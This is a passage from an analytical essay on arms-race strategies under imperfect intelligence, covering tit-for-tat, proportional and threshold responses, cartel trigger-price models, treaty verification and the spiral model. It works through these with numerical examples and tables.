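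Tournament results depend heavily on who enters and how the organisers keep score. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs. The paper doubts the policy lessons people have drawn from that success. When other researchers repeated Axelrod's format twenty years after his 1984 book, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of 50.

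As a real case, Herrera and Kydd discuss relations between the United States and China after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. Chinese leaders described the protests as a Western attempt to overthrow them. The American government saw the crackdown as an unprovoked attack on people asking for democracy and suspended weapons sales and other dealings. Neither side apologised or changed its account, yet in 1994 President Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on its human rights record. In 2000 he welcomed China into the World Trade Organization.

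The case shows that states can resume cooperation without agreeing about the past. It is weaker evidence for this rule, because the United States also had a lot to gain from trade with China. The United States also did not have to decide whether China was secretly adding to its forces, which is the difficulty in an arms race.

### How people respond to errors

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle mistakes. They had 384 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a 7/8 chance after each round that the game would continue. In most sessions a computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so when they saw a partner defect, they couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

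The table compares three error rates in games where cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost.

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in all rounds** | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| **Cooperation right after a partner's first defection** | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| **Return to cooperation after retaliating** | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| **Estimated share of players using tit-for-tat** | 14% | 4% | 7% |

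Players were much more patient when they knew that a defection could be an accident. With an error rate of one in sixteen, they cooperated about as much as players in games without errors. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after the first defection. When errors were possible and cooperation paid well, the most common cooperative strategies were to retaliate only after two or three defections. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used Pavlov.

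Patience was profitable only when there was enough to gain from cooperation. When cooperating gave the partner 1.5 times what it cost, constant defection was the most common and most profitable strategy. When the benefit was at least twice the cost, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. Even at the highest benefit, about 23 per cent of players always defected when the error rate was one in eight.

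In the games with errors, tit-for-tat was never a best reply to itself. When the rewards for cooperation were high, someone facing a tit-for-tat player did better by always cooperating, because this avoided a cycle of alternating retaliation. Tit-for-two-tats was not a best reply to itself either, since a player could exploit it by defecting every other round. It did well in the laboratory partly because few people tried to exploit it this way.

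In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar likewise found that errors made people cooperate less with a partner who followed strict tit-for-tat, and they argue for generosity.

Governments may be less patient than these players, who earned an average of $22 a session and lost very little when they let a defection pass. A government that overlooks a new missile deployment may face those missiles for decades. Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects also saw their partner's actual moves, so they always knew whether a defection had taken place. But the subjects in Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette's experiment, who saw only unreliable signals, also tended to let a single bad signal pass.

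### What counts as building

In all these models a player has only two moves, but an intelligence agency reports numbers. To use tit-for-tat, a state must first decide how large an observed increase must be to count as a buildup.

Suppose A's estimates of B's launchers have random errors that follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 50. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of about 70. If A counts only increases of more than 100 as buildups, it will raise a false alarm in about 8 per cent of quiet periods. It will detect about 92 per cent of real buildups of 200 launchers, but only about 20 per cent of buildups of 40. By Brams and Kilgour's condition, that is enough to deter B from adding 200 launchers but not 40. A lower cutoff would detect more small buildups but raise more false alarms, and no cutoff meets the condition for a buildup of 40.

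Even this calculation gives B the same payoff of 5 for building alone whether it adds 40 launchers or 200. If A's analysts report 200 new launchers, A's tit-for-tat reply is to build, but adding 40, 200 or 400 launchers also counts as the same move in the model. The size of the reply matters most when the report is wrong, because B will then see A's reply as the first buildup, and 400 new launchers will alarm B far more than 40.

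## Proportional response

A state can avoid treating 40 new launchers and 400 as the same move by fitting the size of its reply to the size of what it saw. The simplest rule of this kind is

next buildup = *k* × the rival's perceived buildup,

where *k* is a fixed number, normally between 0 and 1. At *k* = 1 the state matches in full, which is tit-for-tat applied to amounts. At *k* = 0.5 it builds one launcher for every two it thinks its rival has added. Downs and Rocke studied a related strategy, which they called cautious reciprocity.

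Partial matching limits the harm from a single mistake. Suppose neither A nor B is building, but A's analysts wrongly report that B has added 100 launchers. If each side matches half of the other's buildup (*k* = 0.5), A builds 50, B answers with 25, A answers with 12 or 13, and the responses shrink until they stop, after the two have added about 100 launchers in total. At *k* = 0.8 they add 400. At *k* = 1 they keep taking turns building 100 launchers indefinitely, just as two tit-for-tat players keep taking turns retaliating after a mistake.

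### When both sides keep making errors

Analysts make errors every year, so the echoes of different errors overlap. To work out the total effect, we assume that both states use the same *k*, that each replies one year after it observes the other, and that neither has any other reason to build. We also assume that a state that sees its rival cut its forces cuts its own in proportion.

Take random errors first. Let each estimate of a buildup contain an independent error that averages zero and has variance *s*², where the variance is the square of the typical error. This year's buildup is *k* times the sum of the rival's last buildup and the error. Variances of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by *k* multiplies its variance by *k*². In the long run the variance *V* of each state's buildup must therefore satisfy

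V = k²(V + s²), so V = k²s²/(1 − k²).

This comes to 0.33*s*² at *k* = 0.5 and 1.78*s*² at *k* = 0.8. At *k* = 1 the variance has no long-run value because it grows by *s*² every year. If the typical error is 70 launchers, as in the earlier example, yearly buildups typically stray from zero by about 40 launchers at *k* = 0.5 and about 93 at *k* = 0.8. If two states match each other in full, their yearly buildups typically stray by about 350 launchers after 25 years.

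A steady overestimate is more dangerous because its effects all push the same way. If each state overestimates the other's buildup by *B* every year, the average buildup *m* satisfies

m = k(m + B), so m = kB/(1 − k).

That is *B* at *k* = 0.5 and 4*B* at *k* = 0.8. At *k* = 1, each year's buildup is larger than the last by *B*. The table shows each state's yearly buildup when *B* is 100 launchers and neither state is building at the start.

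| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k = 0.5** | 0 | 50 | 75 | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| **k = 0.8** | 0 | 80 | 144 | 195 | 236 | 400 |
| **k = 1** | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | No limit |

If each state began with 1,000 launchers, two full matchers would double their forces by the end of year 5, though neither wanted to build at all. Even at *k* = 0.5, the yearly buildup levels off at 100 launchers, so the forces keep growing.

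*B* is the error in the estimated increase, and it arises when the overcount of the rival's force grows. This can happen if analysts infer the number of new missiles from the size of a factory and wrongly assume that the factory runs at full capacity. A constant overcount does not affect the estimated increase.

The assumption about cuts matters too. If governments build when they see a buildup but never cut when they see a cut, even errors that average zero produce an arms race, because the states act on the overestimates and ignore the underestimates. If the errors are bell-shaped with a typical size of 70 launchers, each state builds an average of about 20 launchers a year at *k* = 0.5. At *k* = 1, the average reaches about 140 a year after ten rounds and keeps rising.

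One moderate state is enough to prevent endless growth. As in Richardson's stability condition, the product of the two states' values of *k* must be less than 1. If A matches B's estimated buildup in full, B matches half of A's, and both overestimate by 100 launchers a year, A's buildup settles at 300 launchers a year and B's at 200. To stabilise the race in this way, B has to accept falling another 100 launchers behind each year.

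Late information has a different effect. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a time lag to Richardson's equations and find that a race which would otherwise settle down becomes unstable once the lag passes a critical length. When the two nations are alike, with weariness α and reaction ρ, their formula for the critical lag reduces to

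π / (2(α + ρ)).

With α = 1 and ρ = 0.5 a year, the limit is about one year. Hill had earlier put it three times higher, which Faria and Martynyuk trace to an error.

Their lag applies to a nation's reaction to its own arms as well as to its rival's. This would describe a government that keeps ordering weapons because it ignores those already on order. If only the information about the rival is late, the same equations settle down at any lag, provided α exceeds ρ. Likewise, a proportional response with *k* below 1 still dies out when intelligence is slow, but a rival has longer to build before the other side responds.

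### The cost of a small k

These results favor a small *k* when both states would rather not build. Suppose instead that B adds 100 launchers a year whatever A does, and that A observes this perfectly and replies a year later. After ten years B has added 1,000. A has added 450 at *k* = 0.5, 720 at *k* = 0.8 and 900 at *k* = 1, so it is behind by 550, 280 and 100 launchers respectively. The deficit at *k* = 1 comes only from the delay and stays at 100, while the other two keep growing.

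A weak reply also gives B less reason to stop. Suppose each launcher a state builds raises its payoff by 2, and each launcher its rival builds lowers it by 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state chooses how much to build. An extra launcher gains B 2 but leads A to build *k* launchers, which lowers B's payoff by 3*k*. B therefore benefits from building unless *k* is above 2/3. If B gives next year's losses a weight of 0.9, *k* must be above 0.74. Half-matching would not deter B, although it handles errors best. If both states replied at 0.74, the weakest response that deters, a steady overestimate of 100 would lead each to build almost 290 launchers a year.

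Unlike in the two-choice game, random error does not weaken this deterrent, because each extra launcher still draws *k* launchers in reply on average. The main tradeoff is between deterring a rival and limiting the effect of bias in one's own estimates, so a state that can calibrate its estimates can use a larger *k*.

### Which graded responses survive

Biologists have studied the same problem using a prisoner's dilemma in which players choose how much to cooperate. They ask which strategies persist in a population where the more successful ones spread. Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, added errors to the game and found that the cooperative strategies able to resist defectors all opened with a high offer, always offered somewhat more than their partner had just given, and offered full cooperation only to a partner who did the same.

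If full cooperation means building nothing, these strategies closely resemble partial matching. A state using one would start with little or no buildup, then respond to every buildup it saw by building a smaller amount. If the response is linear in the rival's observed buildup, this is the proportional rule with *k* below 1.

Wahl and Nowak also found that cooperation can emerge only if

b(1 − p) > c,

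where *b* is the benefit of cooperation, *c* is its cost and *p* is the probability of a mistake. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 2, mistakes must occur less than a third of the time. One way to read the condition is that if a mistake wipes out the return on cooperation with probability *p*, even a partner who matches in full returns only *b*(1 − *p*) on average.

But more cooperative strategies generally replaced the successful ones, and defectors then exploited the replacements. In terms of the arms race, *k* drifts down until it no longer deters. The population either cycles endlessly or settles into a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

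Protection against errors may not be the main benefit of generosity. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that a generous strategy earned the highest possible payoff against itself, with or without errors, because it raised contributions to the most efficient level. In the arms race model, for example, if two states with perfect intelligence are each building 100 launchers a year, full matching keeps them both at 100 indefinitely. At *k* = 0.5 they build 50 the next year, then 25, and soon almost none. Partial matching can therefore wind down a race already under way, which is a stronger argument for it than protection against false alarms alone. The paper reaches the same conclusion as Wahl and Nowak that cooperation remains fragile, since uncooperative strategies can always invade at the equilibrium point. In its simulations, the outcome ranged from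 a lasting mixture that included cooperators to a complete collapse of cooperation, depending on how much new strategies differed from old ones.

André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, reached the opposite conclusion about *k*. In their analysis, only exact matching, combined with a generous opening offer, resists every rival strategy. Any weaker response leaves room for newcomers that do especially well when they meet each other. They argue that Wahl and Nowak's simulations did not show this because random variation almost never produces a slope of exactly 1. When they introduced exact matching by hand in their own simulations, it took over.

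Their proof leaves out errors and assumes that the two players interact long enough to reach a stable level of cooperation. Two exact matchers who keep misreading each other never reach one. For noisy conditions, André and Day favour a gradual version of matching, in which a player moves only part of the way from its own last offer towards its partner's. This reduces the effect of brief mistakes but does not correct a consistent bias. If two states each close a fifth of the perceived gap every year and both overestimate the other's arsenal by 100 launchers, their buildups still rise by 20 a year without limit. Gradual matching closes the real gap between the two states but does not bring their buildups back towards zero.

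The newest large study found less support for reciprocity as a whole. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of players who could transfer any part of an endowment to each other, with every transfer doubled. When players could respond only by matching, by always giving more than they received or by always giving less, cooperative strategies spread and persisted. When players could also use "ambiguous" strategies, answering a low transfer with a higher one and a high transfer with a lower one, cooperation often appeared but never lasted. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, nor did adding mistakes.

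Cooperation collapsed because, while everyone gave generously, nobody's response to a low offer was tested, and those responses drifted until some could be exploited. Arms control may have a similar weakness. After twenty years of mutual restraint, a government could lack the factories or political support it needs to answer a buildup, and its rival might notice before it does.

However, the biological results are a weak guide to the best value of *k* for two governments, because they apply to populations in which strategies multiply and compete over generations. Governments can also change their rules deliberately. André and Day's case against partial matching depends on newcomers meeting one another, which cannot happen when there are only two players.

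### A fixed allowance

A state can also be generous by a fixed amount. Van Lange and colleagues tested this with 184 people who played 53 rounds against a computer program they believed was another person. In each round a player gave away between 0 and 10 coins, each worth twice as much to the receiver. The program returned either exactly what it had received in the previous round or one coin more. In some groups the computer removed two coins from a gift in eight of the rounds without telling the recipient. The table gives the average number of coins participants meant to give.

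| Program's rule | No errors | Errors in both players' gifts | Errors in the participant's gifts | Errors in the program's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact matching** | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| **One coin more** | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

Errors sharply reduced giving to the exact matcher but had no significant effect on giving to the generous program. Without errors, exact matching did slightly better than the generous program, but the difference was not significant.

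The errors in this experiment always made players look less generous than they were, so they acted as a bias. They removed 16 coins over 53 rounds, or about 0.3 a round. Giving one extra coin a round more than made up for that. A state could make a similar allowance by subtracting a fixed number of launchers from each estimate and matching the rest. If the allowance is at least as large as *B*, a steady overestimate no longer compounds, even with full matching.

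A fixed allowance and a small *k* are vulnerable to different kinds of cheating. If a rival adds 100 launchers a year, a state that ignores the first 10 and matches the rest falls behind by 10 a year, while a state that matches half falls behind by 50. If the rival adds only 10 a year, the first state never responds, while the second still adds five.

### Half of what?

A proportion may refer to the rival's yearly buildup, as it has so far, or to its whole force, so two governments can agree to respond at half and still disagree about what that means. Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, presented a "ratio goal" model alongside Richardson's, with curves that give a state's best stock of weapons for each size of its opponent's stock. If each state is content with 90 per cent of what the other has, both forces shrink. If each insists on 110 per cent, both grow without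 limit. Smith mentions a historical example, Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

The size of a proportional response can also depend heavily on whether a state measures buildups in launchers or in percentages. Suppose A has 4,000 launchers and B has 1,000. Both governments can truthfully say that they answer each buildup at half its size, but A measures in percentages and B in launchers. If B adds 100 launchers, its force grows by 10 per cent, so A expands by 5 per cent, which is 200 launchers. B then adds half of 200, or another 100, and the exchange repeats at almost the same size.

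The same thing happens when the forces differ in kind. Smith's examples include an old race between castle design and siege equipment, and he notes that states may compete in missile accuracy as well as in the number of warheads. No obvious number of warheads equals a given gain in accuracy. If A answers new missiles with interceptors, it must decide how many missiles an interceptor is worth, and B may value the interceptor differently. Suppose each reply looks *D* times as large to B as A intended. The exchange dies out only if *k*²*D* is below 1. At *k* = 0.5 the two can disagree by a factor of almost 4, but at *k* = 0.8 only by a factor of about 1.6. Closer matching therefore requires closer agreement about what weapons are worth, which is hard to reach without talking.

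Military spending provides a common unit of comparison, but Smith points out that comparisons depend on the exchange rate and that countries differ in how much capability they get for their money. A rival's budget may also be harder to estimate than its number of launchers.

Large weapons make proportional response difficult even when both sides have the same ones, because no state can answer one new submarine with half a submarine. If both states round up, they match each other in full, and a single false report leads them to build submarines in turn forever. A state could instead build one submarine for every two it sees. That keeps the right proportion over time, but the rival sees no reply to its first submarine and a full-sized one to its second, and may not recognise the rule. If the state rounds down each year, a rival can add one submarine a year without any response, but adding two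 in a year will draw one. The state then has a threshold for retaliation that is set by the size of a submarine rather than the accuracy of its intelligence.

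## Threshold response

Under a threshold response, a state ignores observed buildups below a set size, called its alarm level, and retaliates for a fixed time against larger ones. The best-known model of such a rule comes from economics, because firms in a secret cartel have much the same problem as rivals in an arms race.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, describe firms that have agreed to keep output low and prices high. Each firm would profit by secretly selling more. The firms cannot see each other's output, only the market price. That price falls when a firm cheats, but also when demand is weak. So they agree on a trigger price. While the price stays above it, every firm keeps to its reduced output. When the price drops below it, they go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, with each firm producing whatever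 is most profitable given the others' output. Then they return to low output, whatever the price did in the meantime.

A firm that produces a little more makes an extra profit but also raises the risk of a price war. If the price that triggers a war and the length of the war are well chosen, the risk outweighs the profit and no firm cheats. Price wars still happen, because demand sometimes falls far enough to push the price below the trigger. The firms can infer that weak demand caused the low price, since none of them had a reason to cheat, but they fight the price war anyway. If they excused low prices, each firm would be free to overproduce. Once the war has begun, no firm gains by cutting its output alone.

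In Green and Porter's example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. In this model price wars hold the cartel together, though observers often take them as a sign that it is collapsing. A burst of arms building between two long periods of restraint could likewise mean either that restraint has failed or that the rule behind it is working.

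### From prices to force levels

The rule can be applied to an arms race by replacing the market price with State A's estimate of how much State B built in the latest period. The response starts when the estimate is too high, rather than when the price is too low. Both states build for *n* periods at the rate each would choose if it ignored the other's reaction, then return to restraint. In the simulations in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, each state's rate is the same whatever its rival does. A threat to build at this rate is believable because a state with no hope of cooperation would build that much anyway.

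The firms in a cartel all see the same price, so they start and end a price war together. States usually have separate, secret estimates of each other's buildups, so a false alarm can lead them to punish each other in turn, as under tit-for-tat. A state could prevent this by announcing when its punishment starts and ends, but then the two states are no longer bargaining only through their actions. Green and Porter thought firms could in principle arrive at the rule tacitly, but they assumed an explicit agreement because the rule is complex and needs close coordination.

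The weapons built during a punishment also remain after it ends. If each state adds 20 launchers a period for three periods, each ends up with 60 more than before. False alarms therefore keep raising force levels unless the two states agree to scrap what they built.

Restraint may be incomplete even between punishments. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that when a cartel chooses the best trigger price and punishment length, its firms generally produce more than would maximise their joint profit in a single period. Tighter limits would make cheating more tempting and so require more frequent or longer price wars. As demand becomes more erratic, the firms' best output stays the same or rises. By analogy, two states with poor intelligence about each other's arms may do better to allow each other a modest buildup than to insist on none.

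Riezman's *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information* (1990) applied the rule to governments. Two countries have promised low tariffs, but each can protect its industries in ways the other cannot see. In simple models, for example, a 10 per cent consumption tax combined with a 10 per cent production subsidy has the same effect as a 10 per cent tariff. Riezman's countries therefore watch the volume of one country's imports, which falls if either cheats. When imports drop below a set level, both impose high tariffs for a fixed time. As in the cartel, neither country cheats, but random changes in trade still set off tariff wars. A bill before the United States Congress in the 1980s would have worked similarly, raising tariffs on Japanese goods whenever the trade deficit with Japan exceeded a set level.

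The rule failed when Riezman had the countries watch the terms of trade, the price of one country's exports relative to the other's, and retaliate if it left a set range. The two countries' hidden tariffs push this price in opposite directions. When one country cheats, the price is more likely to leave the range at one end but less likely to leave it at the other, so at least one country can cheat without raising the overall risk of a tariff war.

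Two states that watched only the ratio of their forces would have the same problem, because a secret buildup by A can hide a chance lead by B. They would do better with a separate alarm for each state's buildup.

### Setting the alarm level

Suppose the errors in A's estimate of each period's buildup follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 launchers, and B is tempted to add 20 launchers in secret. With an alarm level of 15 launchers, A raises a false alarm in 7 per cent of periods without a buildup and detects 69 per cent of buildups. The chance that A punishes B falsely at least once in ten quiet periods is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 per cent. If B watches A in the same way, the chance of at least one false punishment by either side is about 75 per cent.

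Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate, *G* what B gains by cheating for one period, *L* what a punishment costs it, and δ the weight B gives to the next period. B risks punishment even if it holds back, so cheating raises the risk only by *d* − *f*. B is deterred if

G ≤ δ(d − f)L.

With the payoffs used so far, B gets 5 instead of 3 by cheating, so *G* is 2. A punishment gives B 1 instead of 3 for *n* periods. The loss is slightly less than the sum of those differences, because a false alarm might have spoiled some of the periods anyway. If only B is under suspicion, Green and Porter's formula gives

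L = 2(1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ + δf(1 − δⁿ)).

With δ at 0.9 and an alarm level of 15, B loses about 4.7 from three periods of punishment. The right-hand side of the deterrence condition is then 2.6, which is enough to deter B. Two periods would give 1.9, which is slightly too little. The table shows the shortest punishment that deters B at each alarm level, and the share of time the two states spend in restraint if B never cheats.

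| Alarm level | False alarms | Buildups detected | Shortest punishment that deters | Time spent in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 16% | 84% | 3 periods | 68% |
| **15** | 7% | 69% | 3 periods | 83% |
| **20** | 2% | 50% | 3 periods | 94% |
| **25** | 0.6% | 31% | 5 periods | 97% |
| **30** | 0.1% | 16% | 12 periods | 98% |

Rare but long punishments waste the least time here. The economist Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that if milder punishments follow a wider range of signals, those signals are less reliable for telling good behaviour from bad. At level 10 an alarm is about 5 times as likely after a buildup as without one, and at level 30 it is more than 100 times as likely. At level 35, however, A would detect so few buildups that even permanent punishment would not deter B.

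The advantage of a high alarm level also depends on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If one estimate in 200 were a gross overcount, perhaps because an analyst mistook a warehouse for a missile plant, alarm levels of 20 and 30 would do equally well, with restraint holding about 92 per cent of the time.

If A averaged four readings, the standard deviation would fall to 5, and an alarm level of 10 would give 2 per cent false alarms and 98 per cent detection. But this takes four periods, in which B could add 80 launchers. If B cheated in only one of the four periods, the average would rise by 5 launchers and the alarm would go off only 16 per cent of the time.

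### When the rival may not need deterring

These calculations assume that B will cheat if it gains from it and hold back otherwise. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, asks where a state should set its threshold if it is unsure whether its rival behaves this way. His example is a treaty that limits the size of nuclear tests. One state measures the other's tests and challenges any that appear to exceed a threshold. The state being monitored may be one of three types. A violator cheats wherever the threshold is set, a complier never cheats, and a deterrable state cheats only if the risk of a challenge is low enough.

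If the tester can certainly be deterred, the inspecting state should choose the highest threshold that still deters, because that gives the fewest false challenges. The condition for deterrence is the same as Brams and Kilgour's. A threshold slightly too high is much worse than one slightly too low, because the tester starts to cheat. A cautious inspector would therefore set it a little below the calculated value.

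When a rival could be one of several types, the best threshold depends on how likely each type is. Weissenberger gives the inspector a payoff of 1 for accepting a tester that complied, 0 for missing a violation and, in one illustration, 0.7 for a false challenge and 0.3 for challenging a real violation. To apply these payoffs to the launcher example, suppose a deterrable B holds back as long as the alarm level is 15 or lower, and A is sure that B is not a violator. At level 15, B holds back whichever type it is, and false alarms reduce A's expected payoff to 0.98. If A stopped watching, its payoff would be 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that B is deterrable. So A should keep the level at 15 unless it thinks *p* is below about 2 per cent.

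If *p* is only 1 per cent, A does best with an alarm level of about 33, which detects 10 per cent of buildups and almost never gives a false alarm. Weissenberger calls this the Bayes solution, in which A gives up on deterrence and weighs the loss from false alarms against the small chance of catching a real buildup. He finds that not monitoring is strictly best only if A gains nothing by challenging a real violation, though monitoring makes little difference when the rival is very probably a complier.

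The best level falls, however, as B becomes more likely to be a violator. If B is certainly not deterrable and is equally likely to be a violator or a complier, the best level in the example is 10. If the chance of a violator is 80 per cent, it is about 3. At the extreme, A would challenge everything, which Weissenberger regards as equivalent to having no treaty.

The result was in line with the views of some American experts in 1991, who wanted less emphasis on verification because the Soviet Union seemed less likely to cheat. But it depends on the probabilities A starts with. If A wrongly puts *p* at 1 per cent, it will choose a level that lets a deterrable rival build.

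### Punishing a rival that is probably innocent

Weissenberger also assumes that the inspector will stick to its announced threshold. Once the tester has complied, the inspector would do better to accept every test, because any challenge would be a mistake. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objects to models with this assumption because they require a government to accuse a rival it believes to be innocent, even when it would prefer to stay silent. He sees no reason to expect this unless something forces the government to keep its word.

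In O'Neill's own model, the observer accuses the rival only when the evidence makes it worthwhile. Some cheating must therefore remain, because the observer would never accuse a rival that never cheated. O'Neill compares two monitoring systems. The first flags 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of cases of compliance, and the second flags 76 and 10 per cent respectively. With the second system, the rival's probability of cheating falls from 53 to 12 per cent, but the probability that a flag is correct also falls, from 63 to 50 per cent. The observer trusts the equipment more, but also has more reason to think that the rival would not dare to cheat. Green and Porter's cartel is the extreme case, in which nobody cheats and every alarm is false.

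The cartel's firms can commit to a price war because none of them loses by joining one that the others are already fighting, and they expect cooperation to resume only afterwards. Two governments can commit to punishment in the same way only if both expect it to happen. Otherwise they would both do better to agree to ignore the alarm, and the threat would no longer deter. Leaders would also have to tell the public that they were paying for new weapons in response to a buildup that probably never happened.

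*Agreements Have a Clock* avoids the difficulty by assuming that monitors never raise false alarms. In its main example, each government gets 2.5 if both keep to a pause in AI development, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1 if both race. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, since the expected payoff from cheating is then 3.2 − 0.32 × 2.2, or about 2.5. If false alarms also ended the pause 7 per cent of the time, the required chance would rise only to about 37 per cent, and the greater harm would come from pauses ending when neither side had cheated.

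Monitoring at the threshold for deterrence also gives little protection if a government cheats anyway. At 32 per cent detection, 68 per cent of attempts succeed. Reducing that success rate to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most that either government in the example would agree to pay for.

### Building below the alarm level

If B built 14 launchers a period to stay just below A's alarm level of 15, random errors would still push A's estimate above 15 in 46 per cent of periods. B therefore has to build much less than the alarm level to stay hidden for long.

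The next table shows when this is worthwhile. The alarm level stays at 15 and the punishment at three periods. B's assumed gain is 0.1 for each launcher it builds secretly, so 20 launchers still bring a gain of 2. The last column is the right-hand side of the deterrence condition.

| Secret buildup in one period | Chance of an alarm | B's gain | Expected cost of the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
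| **5** | 16% | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| **10** | 31% | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| **20** | 69% | 2.0 | 2.62 |
| **30** | 93% | 3.0 | 3.63 |
| **40** | 99% | 4.0 | 3.89 |

The rule deters buildups of 10 to 30 launchers but not of 5 or 40. A buildup of 5 raises the risk of an alarm too little to deter it. A buildup of 40 almost certainly sets off the alarm, but the punishment is no longer than for 20. Green and Porter mention a possible remedy for large violations: making the length of the punishment depend on how far the signal passes the trigger.

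A can deter small steps by lengthening the punishment for every alarm. In this example, a punishment of eight periods would make even one extra launcher unprofitable. But false alarms would also bring longer punishments, and the time spent in restraint would fall from 83 to 65 per cent.

A can also add up the evidence over many periods, but this works poorly against a slow buildup if A estimates each period's production separately. A would have to average 64 periods to detect steps of 5 launchers as accurately as it detects steps of 20 by averaging four. By then, B would have added 320 launchers.

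Counting B's whole force works much better, because the difference between today's count and the first one includes only two counting errors, however much time has passed. If the error in that difference also has a standard deviation of 10, A can set a second alarm at 20 launchers above the original total. The alarm would detect the buildup 98 per cent of the time once B had added 40 launchers, which takes eight periods at 5 a period.

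B may not know A's alarm level, especially if the two states communicate only through their actions. If B thinks the level is 30, it will expect only a 16 per cent chance of an alarm after building 20 launchers. A three-period punishment will not deter it from building, although the true chance is 69 per cent. Uncertainty can weaken deterrence even if B's guess is right on average. Suppose B's best guess is 15, but it thinks the level could easily be 10 higher or lower. B then expects building 20 launchers to raise the chance of an alarm by 49 percentage points instead of 62.

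Announcing the level would correct such mistakes, but B would also learn how large a buildup is likely to escape punishment. A could instead announce a conspicuous limit of the kind Schelling recommended, such as no new launchers at all, and keep its tolerance for error secret. B may still learn roughly what that tolerance is by building a little and seeing whether A responds, but it will learn slowly because it doesn't know what A observed.

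## Choosing a response when the rival's motives are unknown

A government may know exactly what its rival has built and still be unsure how to respond. A firm response may deter an expansionist rival, one that wants territory or influence that others hold. But it gives a security-seeking rival, which arms only because it feels threatened, another reason to arm.

### Why an accurate count may not reveal aims

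In 1963 the United States had more and better long-range nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. In *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, Averch (1963) asked whether American observers could tell if the Soviets wanted superiority or stable deterrence, in which neither side would ever prefer to strike first. The study, which the RAND Corporation prepared for the US Air Force, concluded that American information was too incomplete and too coarse to tell.

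The Soviet missile buildup was hard to interpret because the Soviet Union had started behind. Its missiles took a long time to fire and had little protection, so it needed new ones whether it meant to threaten the United States or only to deter it. Civilian shelters were just as hard to interpret. A state planning a first strike needs them to limit the damage from retaliation, but a frightened state also wants them in case of an accidental war or an American attack. Even a lack of shelters proved little, because an expansionist government that could build them quickly would avoid arousing suspicion by waiting until its new missiles were ready.

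Soviet concessions were no clearer a sign of motive, because either kind of government could offer to scrap missiles it planned to replace anyway and let inspectors watch. Averch therefore warned that even full inspection and nearly perfect intelligence might miss the danger.

In the earlier example, an expansionist rival would build certain weapons with probability 0.9 and a frightened one with probability 0.8, so building them is weak evidence of motive. Even ten independent observations of that kind would raise the probability that the rival is expansionist only from 50 to 76 per cent.

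Averch considered a threshold response, in which the United States would build its own shelters or add to its retaliatory forces once Soviet civil defence reached a set level. That would be expensive, and the United States might be reacting to a government that was merely afraid. The United States could instead keep spare factory capacity for missiles, which might alarm the Soviets less but would take a long time to turn into weapons.

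The argument applies best to a rival that is catching up. A state that is already well ahead and keeps building cannot so easily claim that it only wants to be safe. Averch saw this as a problem for the United States, whose broad research programme might convince the Soviets that the Americans meant to stay ahead.

### How two peaceful states can come to fear each other

According to the spiral model, states that want only security can frighten each other into an arms race. Writers often blamed this on psychological bias. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) showed that it can also happen between governments that reason correctly.

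In his model, each state is either expansionist or security-seeking, and each gathers intelligence about the other's type. The intelligence is sometimes wrong, so a state may be trusting or fearful, and neither state knows what intelligence the other has gathered. In the outcome that produces a spiral, expansionist states and fearful security seekers build, while trusting security seekers hold back.

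Suppose 30 per cent of states are expansionist and intelligence about a state's type is wrong 20 per cent of the time. State A wants only security, and it knows that even if State B does too, there is a 20 per cent chance that a misleading report has frightened B into building. The table gives the probability that A should assign to B being expansionist.

| | Before B moves | After B builds | After B holds back |
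|---|---|---|---|
| **A is trusting** | 10% | 35% | 0% |
| **A is fearful** | 63% | 90% | 0% |

An expansionist B would certainly build, while a security-seeking B would do so only a fifth of the time, so a buildup multiplies the odds that B is expansionist by 5. A's suspicion is therefore reasonable given the evidence, even if B built only because it had received a false report about A. Restraint is also very informative. Kydd found that weak states, and states that arms races and war would hurt badly, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm.

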